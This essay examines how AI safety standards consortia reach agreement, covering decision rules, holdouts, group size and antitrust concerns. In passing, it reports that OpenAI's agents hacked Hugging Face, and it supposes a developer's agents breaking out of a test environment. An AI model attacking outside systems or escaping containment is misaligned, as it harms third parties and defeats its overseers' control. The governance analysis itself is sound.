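# Agreement, holdouts and stalemate in AI safety standards consortia

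## What the consortia are and how they decide

An AI safety standards consortium is a voluntary body in which organisations, most of them companies, work on shared standards, tests or reporting for artificial intelligence. Membership ranges from a handful to more than two hundred. The earliest consortium discussed here dates from July 2023, and the latest exists only as a plan. Much of their work concerns frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, but many members of the larger consortia instead sell chips, cloud services or security software. Since joining is voluntary, a member that dislikes a proposal can oppose it, ignore it or leave. People disagree about whether a larger membership makes agreement easier or harder, and the answer depends partly on what the members want to agree on and partly on what they count as agreement.

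### Standards, tests and incident reports

A safety standard sets out what a developer should do before and after it releases a model: which severe risks to test for, how to protect the model from theft, which safeguards to put on its use, and how to enforce these rules. Many developers already have rules like these, but each wrote its own. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, dates the first of these policies to September 2023. Sixteen companies promised to publish one at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, and four more did so later. Twelve had published one by the time of METR's comparison. A common standard would align these policies, so some companies would have to change what they do.

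An evaluation method is a procedure for finding out what a model can do and whether its safeguards work. It specifies the tasks, the conditions under which the model attempts them and the scoring. Two laboratories that test for the same danger with different tasks cannot easily compare their results, so even companies that disagree about how much risk to accept can benefit from a shared method.

Incident reporting covers who tells whom when an AI system causes harm or nearly does. The industry has no standard way to report security failures and learn from them, according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026). The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* describes a draft scheme, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), that would let organisations learn confidentially from each other's security incidents and near misses. Asking a member to reveal its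 own failures, possibly to its competitors, is a different kind of request from asking it to run a common test.

### The main bodies

Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic announced the Frontier Model Forum on 26 July 2023, as Tech Newsday's *Google, Microsoft form group to create best practices for emerging AI models* (2023) reported. The founders called on other companies to join, according to Campus Technology's *Tech Companies Announce Frontier Model Forum to Address Safe, Responsible AI Development* (2023). According to the Futurum Group's *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, and Anthropic Form AI Industry Group*, a member must develop and deploy frontier models as the forum defines them, show a strong commitment to their safety, and be willing to contribute to joint work. Few companies could meet these conditions, so the forum is small by design, and its members have a say in who qualifies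 because the forum defines what counts as a frontier model.

When the Frontier Model Forum launched, its founders had yet to settle its charter, governance and funding. The launch statement promised an advisory board of people with varied backgrounds, and a working group and an executive board to lead the work. It did not say how the executive board would decide when its members disagreed. By 2025 the forum was publishing issue briefs, technical reports and public comments, and had workstreams on biology, cyber risks, AI security and safety frameworks.

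The AI Safety Institute Consortium differs from the others in that it was convened by a government agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which handles measurement and standards for the United States. It had more than 200 members at launch, including AI developers, academics, researchers from government and industry, and civil society organisations, according to NVIDIA's *National Institute of Standards and Technology Launches Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium*. The Frontier Model Forum, itself a smaller consortium, joined as a founding member.

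The chip company NVIDIA announced the Open Secure AI Alliance on 27 July 2026, days after news broke that OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Muncaster (2026), in *NVIDIA’s Open Security AI Alliance Is Missing Some Big Names*, counted nearly 40 companies at the launch. By 4 August the alliance had more than 120 member organisations, according to NVIDIA's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency*. In October Mark Weatherford, NVIDIA's head of cybersecurity policy, said "hundreds and hundreds of companies" were waiting to be vetted, according to Tech.eu's *Nvidia defends open source AI alliance* (2026).

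The fourth body does not exist yet. OpenAI disclosed on 15 September 2026 that it was working with Anthropic and Google to create it (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). It is tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and is modelled on FINRA, the organisation through which US brokerage firms regulate themselves.

| Body | Founded | Members | Decision rule | Output |
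|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | July 2023 | Four founding frontier developers; others may join if they meet its criteria | Launch statement gives none and leaves governance to a later charter | Issue briefs, technical reports, information-sharing |
| AI Safety Institute Consortium | February 2024 | More than 200 at launch: companies, universities, government researchers, civil society | Members' launch announcements give none | Set up to develop methods and standards for measuring AI safety |
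| Open Secure AI Alliance | July 2026 | More than 120, mostly technology and security companies | None on its website in September 2026 | Open security tools; SAFE draft on incident reporting |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Planned for late 2026 or early 2027 | Three companies preparing it | Not announced | None yet; plans cover testing, incident reports and auditors |

The column of decision rules, which lists the share of members or the test required to adopt a proposal, has the least information. The Open Secure AI Alliance's home page, *AI security has to be built in the open*, invites industry, researchers and governments to join and links to the SAFE draft, but includes neither a charter nor a voting rule. Even the membership terms of the planned Authority are undecided, according to 李 in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, which relays The Information's original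 report. Stan (2026) writes in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that nobody has set out the Authority's enforcement powers.

Headcounts can also mislead, because the members of a consortium rarely all decide together. *Standards Governance Structures*, a chapter from a guide to standards law, explains that a governing board usually sets direction, approves budgets and admits members, while working groups draft the texts. Each working group has a charter that fixes its scope, deliverables and decision rule. Many larger organisations sell membership in tiers. The top tier pays the highest dues and sits on the board, and the lowest may only observe. The SAFE draft fits this pattern so far. A working group wrote it, and the Linux Foundation names five of the more than 120 members as contributors: Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, NVIDIA and Red Hat. An alliance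 of that size may therefore bargain in a group not much larger than the Frontier Model Forum.

The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source software projects, now runs the alliance. Network scholars call a separate body set up to run a network on its members' behalf a network administrative organisation. The Linux Foundation fits this description by function more than by origin, since it is older than the alliance. *Standards Governance Structures* finds that in projects hosted by such a foundation, engineers settle technical questions by consensus, while a board of dues-paying companies votes on money and strategy. The engineers and the board do not always agree. It is not yet public whether the alliance will divide its decisions this way.

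### Consensus, rough consensus and votes

Standards bodies most often call agreement "consensus", and politicians use the word too. The White House told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to find industry consensus before the government got involved, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog*, which also relayed reporting by The Information. Industry consensus could mean anything from the assent of three companies to that of several hundred.

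ISO/IEC Guide 2, the vocabulary that the two main international standards organisations share, defines consensus more narrowly, as general agreement with no sustained opposition on substantial issues from any important part of the interests concerned, reached through a process that tries to take every party's views into account and reconcile conflicting arguments. A note adds that consensus need not imply unanimity. Someone has to judge whether an issue is substantial, whether opposition is sustained, and whether the objector speaks for an important interest. An objection on a minor point does not block a standard, but a single objector on a major point may well do so if it is, say, the only maker of a component that everyone needs, even if fifty more members disagree with it.

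In testimony on openparliament.ca, a witness told Canadian parliamentarians how committees at one standards body reach decisions. The organisers record and discuss every viewpoint. If a member holds firmly to a point, discussion focuses on it until the member is ready to accept that the committee has considered and incorporated the view. In the witness's account, a member can accept this, and so consent to the standard, without agreeing with the result.

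Rough consensus requires even less agreement. A chair can declare it after judging that the group has answered every objection, even if some objectors remain unsatisfied. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet and has no formal membership, works this way.

Voting rules replace the chair's judgement with a count. Unanimity requires every member to accept a proposal, so any one member can block it. A supermajority rule requires a set share of the votes above one half, commonly two thirds or three quarters. An organisation using such a rule must also decide whose votes to count, since a two-thirds vote of the board can produce a quite different result from a two-thirds vote of all members.

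### Holdouts, delay and stalemate

An inside holdout is a consortium member that withholds its agreement. An example would be a company that took part in the SAFE working group but refused to accept a deadline for reporting incidents. Some inside holdouts will change their position in exchange for a concession. Others keep their position whatever the other members do, and a group of these is called a committed minority.

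An outside holdout is an organisation whose participation matters and which declines to join or sign. Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI roughly fit this description for the Open Secure AI Alliance. They build many of the models whose failures would be most useful to report to an incident exchange, but none of them is among the 122 partners named in NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance*. They may not all have declined to join. Asked about OpenAI's absence, Weatherford replied that a number of big companies had not signed and that many applicants were still waiting for approval. Tech.eu also notes an earlier report that OpenAI and Google had signed the open letter from which the alliance grew, so their absence need not mean that they reject its aims. The distinction between outside holdouts and dissenting members matters because a voting rule can override only members.

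Disagreement often only delays a standard. The witness in the Canadian testimony said that a committee whose members already agree can finish a standard in two or three meetings, while others need two or three years and sometimes bring in new people along the way. In a stalemate, no proposal can pass and no party will concede, so more meetings do not help unless someone's interests or the decision rule changes. A delay and a stalemate can look the same from outside for months.

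Some delay is deliberate. *Standards Governance Structures* describes dominant companies that join a competing standards effort to slow it down by proposing endless amendments and contesting procedure without offering an alternative. If the other members also refuse to give way, the dispute becomes a war of attrition, in which waiting hurts each side but each hopes the other will concede first. A company that already leads the market may lose little by waiting, or even profit from it.

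### A worked example

The decision rule matters more as a group grows. Suppose a consortium puts a finished draft to a single vote, and each of its $n$ members accepts it with probability 0.95, independently of the others. Under a unanimity rule, the draft passes with probability $0.95^n$. Under a two-thirds rule, it passes if at least two thirds of the members accept.

| Members | Votes needed for two thirds | Probability that all accept | Probability of passing by two thirds |
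|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 0.86 | 0.993 |
| 6 | 4 | 0.74 | 0.998 |
| 20 | 14 | 0.36 | above 0.999 |
| 120 | 80 | 0.002 | above 0.999 |

Three companies, the number now preparing the Standards Authority, would usually reach unanimity. A body of 120, the size of the Open Secure AI Alliance, would almost never do so, even though each member is just as likely to accept a draft. To match the three companies' 0.86 probability of unanimity, each of the 120 members would have to reject only about one draft in 780, rather than the one in 20 assumed in the example. Under the two-thirds rule, the draft is nearly certain to pass at every size.

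If one member is certain to oppose a proposal, unanimity is impossible in a group of any size. Under a two-thirds rule with three members, both of the others must accept, and the probability of passing falls from 0.993 to 0.90. With 120 members under the same rule, the change is too small to notice. This loss of a dissenter's power to decide the outcome as members are added is dilution, and it happens in this example only because the rule lets a proposal pass without every member's support.

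The assumption that members vote independently does not hold for real blocs. The alliance's list of partners includes Microsoft and GitHub, which Microsoft owns, as well as IBM and Red Hat, which IBM owns. Companies in the same line of business tend to share interests even without common ownership. Voting procedure can also make votes dependent. *Standards Governance Structures* describes the DVD Copy Control Association, which licensed the copy protection on DVDs and whose film studios, electronics manufacturers and computer companies voted as separate groups on certain matters. Within each group, the companies reportedly voted one after another in view of the rest, so later voters knew how earlier ones had voted.

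Blocs can make agreement easier or harder. If the 120 members form three blocs of 40 that each vote as one, only three decisions are needed, and the probability of unanimity rises from 0.002 to 0.86. The two-thirds rule also still works, since any two blocs supply the 80 votes. But if one member moves from one bloc to another, the larger bloc has 41 votes and the rest have 79, so it can block every proposal by itself, even though the total number of members hasn't changed.

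The example also leaves out bargaining. Members who reject a draft can ask for a new one, and the long committee work described in the Canadian testimony is largely an effort to make each member more likely to accept before the vote. So 0.002 is the chance that 120 members all accept a given text. The chance that they ever agree on some text could be much higher, though that text might be weaker.

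### Three positions on size

Some argue that a consortium should stay small and consist of the leading developers, because each additional member brings another set of interests to reconcile and might refuse to agree. Supporters of broad membership reply that standards need the consent of those they will affect, and that a lone objector has less power to stop a large group than a small one. A third view is that agreement depends mainly on how far members' interests diverge and which decision rule they adopt, and less on how many members there are.

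## The case for a small group of leading developers

Supporters of a small consortium want the few companies that build the most capable models to agree on strict rules first and later admit others that accept them. The three companies preparing the Standards Authority are one example. The argument rests mostly on economics and the study of treaties, so applying it to AI developers is an inference.

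### Why small groups supply shared goods

In *The Logic of Collective Action*, the economist Olson (1965) asked why people who share an interest often fail to act on it. He studied collective goods, which benefit everyone in a group once anyone provides them. A published test for dangerous capabilities is one such good, because a developer can use it without having helped pay for it. Each consortium member therefore has a reason to let the others pay.

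Suppose a collective good costs $C$ and is worth $V_g$ to the whole group, and member $i$ receives a share $F_i$ of that value. Member $i$ gains by paying the entire cost itself if $F_i V_g > C$. In an invented example, a test suite costs $10 million and saves the industry $60 million. If three developers benefit equally, each receives $20 million and would rather buy the suite alone than go without. If twelve benefit equally, each receives $5 million and none will buy it alone. But if one of the twelve receives a quarter of the benefit, or $15 million, it has reason to pay, and the other eleven get the suite for nothing. Olson thought unequal groups like this were the most likely to obtain the collective good, at the expense of their largest member.

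Olson called a group privileged if at least one member would provide the good alone. In an intermediate group no member would, but the group is small enough that members notice when another stops contributing, so they may or may not reach an agreement. In a latent group nobody notices, and Olson expected no collective action without compulsion or a separate reward for contributors. Larger groups are also harder to organise. A handful of frontier developers would plausibly form a privileged or intermediate group, while several hundred technology companies could easily be a latent one.

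Olson supported the theory with research on committees. In a large bank, subgroups that took action averaged 6.5 members, and those that did not averaged 14. US Senate subcommittees averaged 5.4 members. In an experiment with boys, groups of five generally outperformed groups of twelve. Most of these groups were parts of much larger organisations, as the SAFE working group is, so these findings are not strong evidence for a small consortium.

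A more basic objection is that the invented example holds the total saving at $60 million however many developers share it. If each developer instead saves $20 million regardless of how many others use the suite, each of a hundred developers is as willing to pay as each of the three was. The sociologists Oliver and Marwell made this point in *The Paradox of Group Size in Collective Action* (1988) about goods with "jointness of supply", which cost the same however many people enjoy them. A larger group is more likely to get such a good because it is more likely to include someone able and willing to pay for it. They imagined computer centres where one user in a hundred would pay the whole fee for a network connection. A centre with 10 users then has about a 10 per cent chance of getting connected, one with 100 users has about a 60 per cent chance, and one with 1,000 is virtually certain to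 succeed. Olson knew of this exception but thought it trivial in practice, because the lone payer would buy far less than a growing group needed.

Olson's argument depends on what the consortium supplies. A test suite is mostly software, so another user adds little to its cost, but running the tests takes computing power and staff time for every additional model. If members pool those costs, a larger membership makes testing more expensive, and his argument applies.

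Olson's group consists of everyone who benefits, whether or not they have joined anything. A fourth developer kept out of a consortium can still use a published test. His theory gives the leading developers a reason to start without waiting for the rest, but little reason to turn away a company that wants to help pay.

### Trust, secrets and strictness

The reasons for turning companies away have more to do with trust. In a group of three, each company can watch the other two and knows who broke a promise. Three members have three pairwise relationships to maintain, while 120 have 7,140. A small group can also keep secrets more easily. If each company that receives a confidential report has a 1 per cent chance of leaking it, independently of the others, the chance of a leak is about 3 per cent with three recipients and 70 per cent with 120.

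That calculation treats every recipient as an equal risk, but the members of a small group of leading developers are one another's closest competitors and have the most to gain from a rival's secrets. A security company in a broad alliance might be more likely to leak a report but less able to exploit it.

A small group of rivals may still fail to agree. When the Frontier Model Forum began, Gartner analyst Avivah Litan said there was practically no chance that its founders, as "diehard competitors", would find a common solution and get it implemented everywhere, according to ITPro's *Big Tech AI alliance has 'almost zero' chance of achieving goals*. The forum has since published joint technical reports, though a report is easier to agree on than a rule that members must follow.

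The claim that small groups adopt stricter rules has a better-developed theory behind it. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1998), in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism*, argued that states founding an international organisation may do well to admit members in sequence, according to their preferences. Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, illustrates their reasoning with eleven countries that pollute a shared body of water. The countries differ in how much they want to pollute, and members set one limit for all by majority vote, so the limit is the one that the middle member prefers. The middle member is the sixth-cleanest country if all eleven join but the third-cleanest if only the five cleanest do, so the smaller group sets a tighter limit. Political scientists call the number of members an agreement's breadth and the strictness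 of its obligations its depth, and in this model more breadth means less depth.

The advice is therefore to start with those willing to accept a strict limit and admit others as they become willing. Gilligan disputes the general claim but gives the European Community as a case that seems to fit it. It began with six states, partly because other countries in western Europe did not want to integrate their economies as far.

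### An invented example: days of outside testing

Five imaginary developers, A to E, are each about to release a model and are negotiating how many days outside testers should have with each one beforehand. A will accept at most 60 days, B 45, C 30, D 10 and E none. Consortium members must agree unanimously on one testing period for all of them, so the least willing member decides its length. Developers outside the consortium allow no outside testing.

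| Members | Days required of each | Total tested days |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 60 |
| A, B | 45 | 90 |
| A, B, C | 30 | 90 |
| A, B, C, D | 10 | 40 |
| A, B, C, D, E | 0 | 0 |

Testing is highest with two or three members and falls to zero when all five join. Majority voting would not solve this. The five would settle on 30 days, the middle preference, but D and E could leave rather than comply, which would return the consortium to three members and 90 days.

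Two members at 45 days and three at 30 days give the same total, but the order of admission matters. If A and B start alone, they can set 45 days and let C join once it accepts that period. If C later accepts, the total rises to 135. If C is a founder, the rule starts at 30 days and C can veto any later increase. Waiting to admit C works only if something eventually changes its mind, such as pressure from customers or a government.

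Total tested days is a crude measure of safety, however, because it treats a day of testing as equally useful whichever developer's model is tested. Suppose D builds the most dangerous models, and a day of testing one of them is worth $w$ days of testing anyone else's. The consortium of three still scores 90. Adding D changes the score to $30 + 10w$, which is higher if $w$ is above 6. So if D is ten times as dangerous as the others, it is worth cutting everyone's testing to ten days to bring D in. If E is the most dangerous developer, admitting it on these terms achieves nothing, however large the danger, because E accepts no testing.

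The measure also assumes that testers learn as much on the sixtieth day as on the first. If they find nearly everything they are going to find within ten days, three members provide 30 useful days of testing and four provide 40, so the broader group does better even if D's models are no more dangerous than anyone else's. The case for a small group is strongest when thorough testing takes a long time and the reluctant developers are not the ones to worry about, and it's far from obvious that both conditions hold for AI.

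### Companies outside the agreement

So far the example assumes A will accept 60 days whatever its competitors do. But E can release a comparable model two months earlier and take A's customers, so A might accept much less. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes this problem on a larger scale: AI leaders increasingly think a slowdown may be needed, but none can risk slowing down alone.

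Olson's distinction between inclusive and exclusive goods helps to show when outsiders do serious damage. An inclusive good, such as a tax cut that an industry lobbies for, is worth just as much to those who worked for it when others benefit too. An exclusive good is fixed in amount, so participants lose whatever outsiders take. Olson's example is a price that firms raise by jointly restricting output. One firm that stays out can expand its sales until it has captured the whole gain, so such schemes usually need every firm in the market, and any holdout can demand most of the profit in return for joining. Research on how to test a model is close to an inclusive good, but a rule that delays releases is somewhat like an exclusive one, because outsiders can win the customers that members give up by waiting.

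The members' threats against outsiders are also weak. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* points out that a subgroup may gain by providing a good for everyone at its own expense, but it cannot punish free riders by withdrawing the good without harming itself. A and B could threaten to stop testing unless E starts, but if they carried out the threat they would lose protection they want.

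Defenders of a small group can reply that it needs to include only the companies that could take business from its members. A developer whose models are two years behind gains little from a rival's 45-day delay. On this view, the right size depends on how many companies are close to the frontier. Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026) reports that in March 2026 Ryan Baasch, deputy director of the White House's National Economic Council, counted at least five frontier laboratories, with a different one pulling ahead on some benchmark every week. If he is right, an agreement among three leaves out at least two close competitors.

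Compulsion would remove that advantage. Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed that developers begin by voluntarily submitting models for review 30 days before general release (Deutscher, 2026, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis calls for creation of AI standards body*). The trial would inform a formal assessment that might later become mandatory. This resembles the sequence that Downs and his colleagues recommend, except that the last companies would join because the law required it. The small group would then need to hold together only until a government acts, which is not guaranteed.

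### Gilligan's reply: different obligations

Gilligan argues that the conflict between breadth and depth comes from assuming that every member must do the same thing. He imagines three countries that share a body of water. Two want to cut pollution sharply and the third does not. Letting the first two pollute more would not attract the third, which wants only to keep its own emissions high. A treaty could instead set low limits for the first two and a higher limit for the third, still below what it emits now, and all three would gain.

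His formal model gives country $i$ the utility

$$U_i = -(x_i - z_i)^2 - \sum_{j \neq i} x_j^2,$$

where $x_i$ is how much the country pollutes and $z_i$ is how much it would choose to pollute if left alone. A country thus loses by moving away from its preferred level and also loses from everyone else's pollution. One country proposes a treaty with a separate limit for each country it invites, and all of those invited must accept.

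In a numerical example with five countries, four prefer to emit 1 unit each and the fifth prefers 2, so they emit 6 units without a treaty. A treaty among all five cuts the total to 2.18. If the other four exclude the fifth country, the total is 3.47. The fifth country then emits 2 units, and the other four together emit 1.47 instead of the 0.84 they emit under the full treaty. They emit less under the full treaty because the fifth country's cuts benefit them by more than they need in order to sign, so the country drafting the treaty can ask them for deeper cuts.

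For the five developers, this reply means letting each member accept its own maximum. The total number of tested days then rises with membership from 60 to 105, 135 and 145, and stays at 145 when E joins and does nothing. No uniform rule in the table produces a total close to 145. One precedent outside AI is the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals. Gilligan notes that it let countries' levels differ, and that its first members accounted for 82 per cent of world consumption of the main chemicals it covered.

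Two of the model's assumptions make it hard to apply to AI companies. The first, which Gilligan points out, is that the treaty needs the consent of every country invited. In the numerical example, the fifth country would do better if the others went ahead without it, but its refusal only prolongs the talks, so it signs. A developer that declines to join a voluntary consortium doesn't face this problem, because the others can and often do proceed without it. The second assumption is that the cost of cutting one's own pollution doesn't depend on what others do, as the first term of the formula shows. This is probably false for competing developers. Waiting 60 days hurts A much more if D waits only ten, so A may insist on equal periods even though it would accept a long one.

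Some standards are also useful only if they are uniform. Gilligan accepts that a trade-off can arise where members need a single policy, as in a currency union. Among AI standards, a shared test method has to be the same for every member, but waiting periods could differ.

The conflict may also appear later, as an agreement grows. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, a study of the GATT and its successor, the World Trade Organization, argues that even if a large founding membership does no harm, an organisation that decides by consensus may become less able to promote cooperation as it adds members. Separate obligations would let D join the testing consortium at ten days, but D might then also have a say in any change to the tests.

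### Who writes the rules

Leading developers have commercial reasons to want a standard that smaller companies find hard to meet. On 13 September 2026 Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected to who writes the rules and whose interests they protect. The Straits Times reported that he had accused the dominant American laboratories of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety.

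Olson's theory makes it reasonable to suspect that leading developers would use safety standards to keep out rivals, though it does not prove that they would. He observed that the same organisation may welcome new members when it lobbies a government and try to keep competitors out when it acts in a market. Labour unions, for example, could call for working-class solidarity while using apprenticeship rules to limit entry to a trade. A group of developers could likewise want both safer models and fewer rivals. Admitting developers in sequence makes this worse, because latecomers must accept rules they did not help write, and it would be hard to tell whether a developer was refused entry for weak safety or because it was a competitive threat.

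Hassabis's proposal would put independent technical experts and representatives of open-source development on the board. The proposal's model, FINRA, also works under a public supervisor, the Securities and Exchange Commission. Such arrangements could help stop founders from writing self-serving rules while keeping the number of member companies small, provided that the board has real authority over the companies that pay for it.

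### The antitrust question

US antitrust law restricts agreements among competitors to limit competition. Felstead argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) that joint testing, shared information and pooled resources could reduce catastrophic risks, but that the prospect of antitrust scrutiny may deter companies from even demonstrably beneficial collaboration. In *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (2026), he writes that policymakers already have the tools to remove this fear.

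The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department had not settled the matter by the spring of 2026. They had withdrawn their 2000 general guidelines on collaboration among competitors without replacing them, and then opened a joint inquiry into possible new guidance. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), an advocacy group, asked them in its comments to address AI safety and security specifically.

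Officials' public remarks offered some encouragement but no assurance. Baasch said in March that concentration did not seem to be a problem in AI and that enforcers should be wary of intervening. In August the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, called competition among model developers "pretty ferocious" and saw greater risks in chips, power and construction, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026). Both were talking about the state of the market, and an unlawful agreement would harm a competitive market. Omeed Assefi, the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, spoke more directly about collaboration in April. Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) reported that he wanted America to be an AI "giant" but also wanted to make sure that companies did not break the rules on sharing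 information and collaborating.

The legal risk probably depends on what the companies agree to do. After Anthropic raised the idea of a coordinated and verified pause in AI development, Felstead (2026) warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law might prevent one. A shared method for testing models leaves each company free to decide when to release. The 45-day rule in the example removes that freedom, and an agreement between market leaders to hold back their products looks more like a restriction of output. The strict rules that are supposed to justify keeping the group small may therefore also be the ones its members have most trouble adopting lawfully.

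## The case for a broad membership

Supporters of a broad consortium want it to include most of the industry, along with people who don't build AI models, such as security researchers, customers and academics. They argue that its rules would apply to more systems and that its members would know more about how those systems fail. They also expect that neither a few founders nor a lone objector could control the outcome. Admitting more companies would partly answer Gomez's objection that a few American laboratories were writing rules for everybody else. It would not make an agreement to delay releases lawful, because a large group of companies can still be a cartel.

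### Coverage and expertise

A voluntary rule binds only the companies that accept it, so three developers can agree on excellent safeguards while everyone else's models go without. How much each new member helps depends on the risk. If the concern is that a developer's own agents will break out of a test environment, each company that adopts the rule removes some of the risk, roughly in proportion to how many capable agents it runs. But someone who wants help with a cyberattack can choose the least protected model that is capable enough. Adding members therefore does little to prevent misuse until the consortium includes nearly every developer of a sufficiently capable model, which a voluntary body may never achieve.

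Hassabis wants his proposed standards body to cover every frontier-class model, open or closed, from any country, with exemptions for start-ups and academic systems. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* points out that he does not explain how an American body would make Chinese developers submit their models.

The argument from expertise is easier to accept, though it supports wide consultation more than wide membership. Frontier developers know how they build their models, but other people may see the failures first. Hugging Face, for instance, saw the attack by OpenAI's agents from the victim's side. A consortium can take evidence from such people without giving them a vote. Supporters of broad membership can reply that developers find it easier to ignore an adviser than a voter.

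### Openness and balance

Established standards bodies have rules about who must be able to take part. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which accredits many of the organisations that write standards in the United States, requires them to admit anyone directly and materially affected by a standard. They may not set undue financial barriers or let one interest dominate. ANSI's usual criteria are that no single category of interest, such as producers, makes up more than a third of a committee writing a safety standard, or a majority of a committee writing any other standard.

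A committee of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would fail this test, because all three are producers. For them to keep their three seats, the committee would need at least six more members from other categories, such as customers and independent experts. That would make nine members, so balance doesn't require a large body. Size doesn't guarantee balance either, since a consortium of 120 technology companies could be badly unbalanced. ANSI's rules bind only the organisations that seek its accreditation, so a private consortium can ignore them. Hassabis's plan would provide some balance, because independent members would hold a majority on the board.

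### Entrenchment

Leading companies can entrench themselves through a rule that looks neutral. Suppose a consortium requires a test costing $5 million for each new model. A developer with $10 billion in annual revenue spends 0.05 per cent of it on the test, while one with $50 million spends 10 per cent. A committee of large developers has little reason to look for a cheaper test. A small developer on the committee would probably ask for one, or for a shared testing facility.

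Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Jensen Huang of NVIDIA have reportedly raised the same concern. They objected to a body on Hassabis's model partly because it might give more power to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to NDTV Profit, which relayed a Wall Street Journal report based on unnamed sources. They also worried about who would get a seat, according to *‘AI 규제’ 막은 빅테크 3인방…젠슨황·저커버그·머스크, 트럼프 설득*, Segye Ilbo's Korean account of the same report.

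A related dispute concerns open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. According to Expansión, Meta, NVIDIA and Microsoft have argued that broad restrictions on these models would reduce competition and favour closed providers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Twenty-five companies and groups signed a letter in July 2026 urging the US government not to crack down on open weights. Constantin (2026) noted in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had not signed, and judged that they would gain most from a crackdown.

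The objectors have their own interests. Meta and SpaceXAI compete with the three laboratories, and NVIDIA sells chips to developers of every size. They also didn't ask for a broader body. Zuckerberg argued that each laboratory could set a safe pace for itself, and Huang said no new laws or regulations were needed. Their complaint supports a broad consortium only if some consortium will write the rules anyway. It's also unclear whether the three laboratories want to entrench themselves, since they first sought federal oversight, as Stan notes, and a federal supervisor could have restrained them too. But a company that can easily afford to comply may welcome strict supervision of everyone.

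Breadth would weaken the founders only if the new members had real votes and used them independently.

### How far a dissenter's power falls

Take a consortium with an odd number of members, $n$, that decides by simple majority. One member opposes a proposal, and each of the others is equally likely to vote for or against it, independently of the rest. The dissenter casts the deciding vote only if the others split evenly, which happens with probability

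$$P = \binom{n-1}{(n-1)/2}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{n-1} \approx \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi(n-1)}}.$$

With three members, the other two can vote in four equally likely ways. Two of these are ties, so the probability is 0.50. The approximation on the right is good for large groups. The last column below gives the probability for a more popular proposal, which each of the others has an 80 per cent chance of accepting.

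| Members | Chance of casting the deciding vote, others evenly inclined | Same chance, others 80 per cent likely to accept |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| 7 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| 21 | 0.18 | 0.002 |
| 121 | 0.07 | less than one in a trillion |

When opinion is evenly divided, each member's power falls more slowly than the membership grows. A consortium of 121 has about forty times as many members as one of three, but each member keeps about a seventh of the power it would have in the smaller group. If most members favour the proposal, however, a lone dissenter in a large group has almost no chance of stopping it.

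None of this helps under unanimity, where a single refusal blocks a proposal in a group of any size. A member's chance of casting the deciding vote still falls as the group grows, from 0.25 with three members to 0.016 with seven if each is equally likely to accept or refuse, but only because someone else has usually blocked the proposal already. Once negotiators have persuaded 120 of the 121 members, the last one decides whether the proposal passes, so a broad consortium that insists on unanimity gets the opposite of what its supporters want.

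The calculation also fails for members who vote as a bloc. If 11 of the 121 always vote together and the other 110 vote independently, each equally likely to vote for or against, the bloc decides the outcome whenever between 50 and 60 of the others vote in favour. This happens about 71 per cent of the time. A bloc of 21, with about a sixth of the votes, decides it about 96 per cent of the time. A large developer could come close to having that much influence if twenty smaller members depended on its investment or cloud services and followed its lead, so admitting such companies would strengthen the developer.

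Diluting dissenters' influence may also be a mistake for a safety consortium, because the lone objector may be the member that thinks a test is too weak. A majority outvotes that member as easily as it outvotes a company protecting its profits. The objector might still persuade others. Experiments on committed minorities examine that possibility, but this calculation leaves it out.

### Responsible Care

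Two older schemes, one for chemicals and one for nuclear power, were meant to bring much or all of an industry under common safety rules. Any conclusions about AI companies drawn from them are inferences.

The US Chemical Manufacturers Association created the chemical scheme, Responsible Care, in October 1989. An accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people in 1984, and polls showed that most of the public did not distinguish between chemical companies. The association made the programme a condition of membership. Its six codes contained more than 100 management practices but set no limits on pollution. A company had to reduce its waste, for example, but could choose how much. Members graded their own progress each year and sent the association the results, signed by the chief executive. The association threatened to expel persistent offenders, though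 it had not expelled anyone by the time researchers evaluated the programme.

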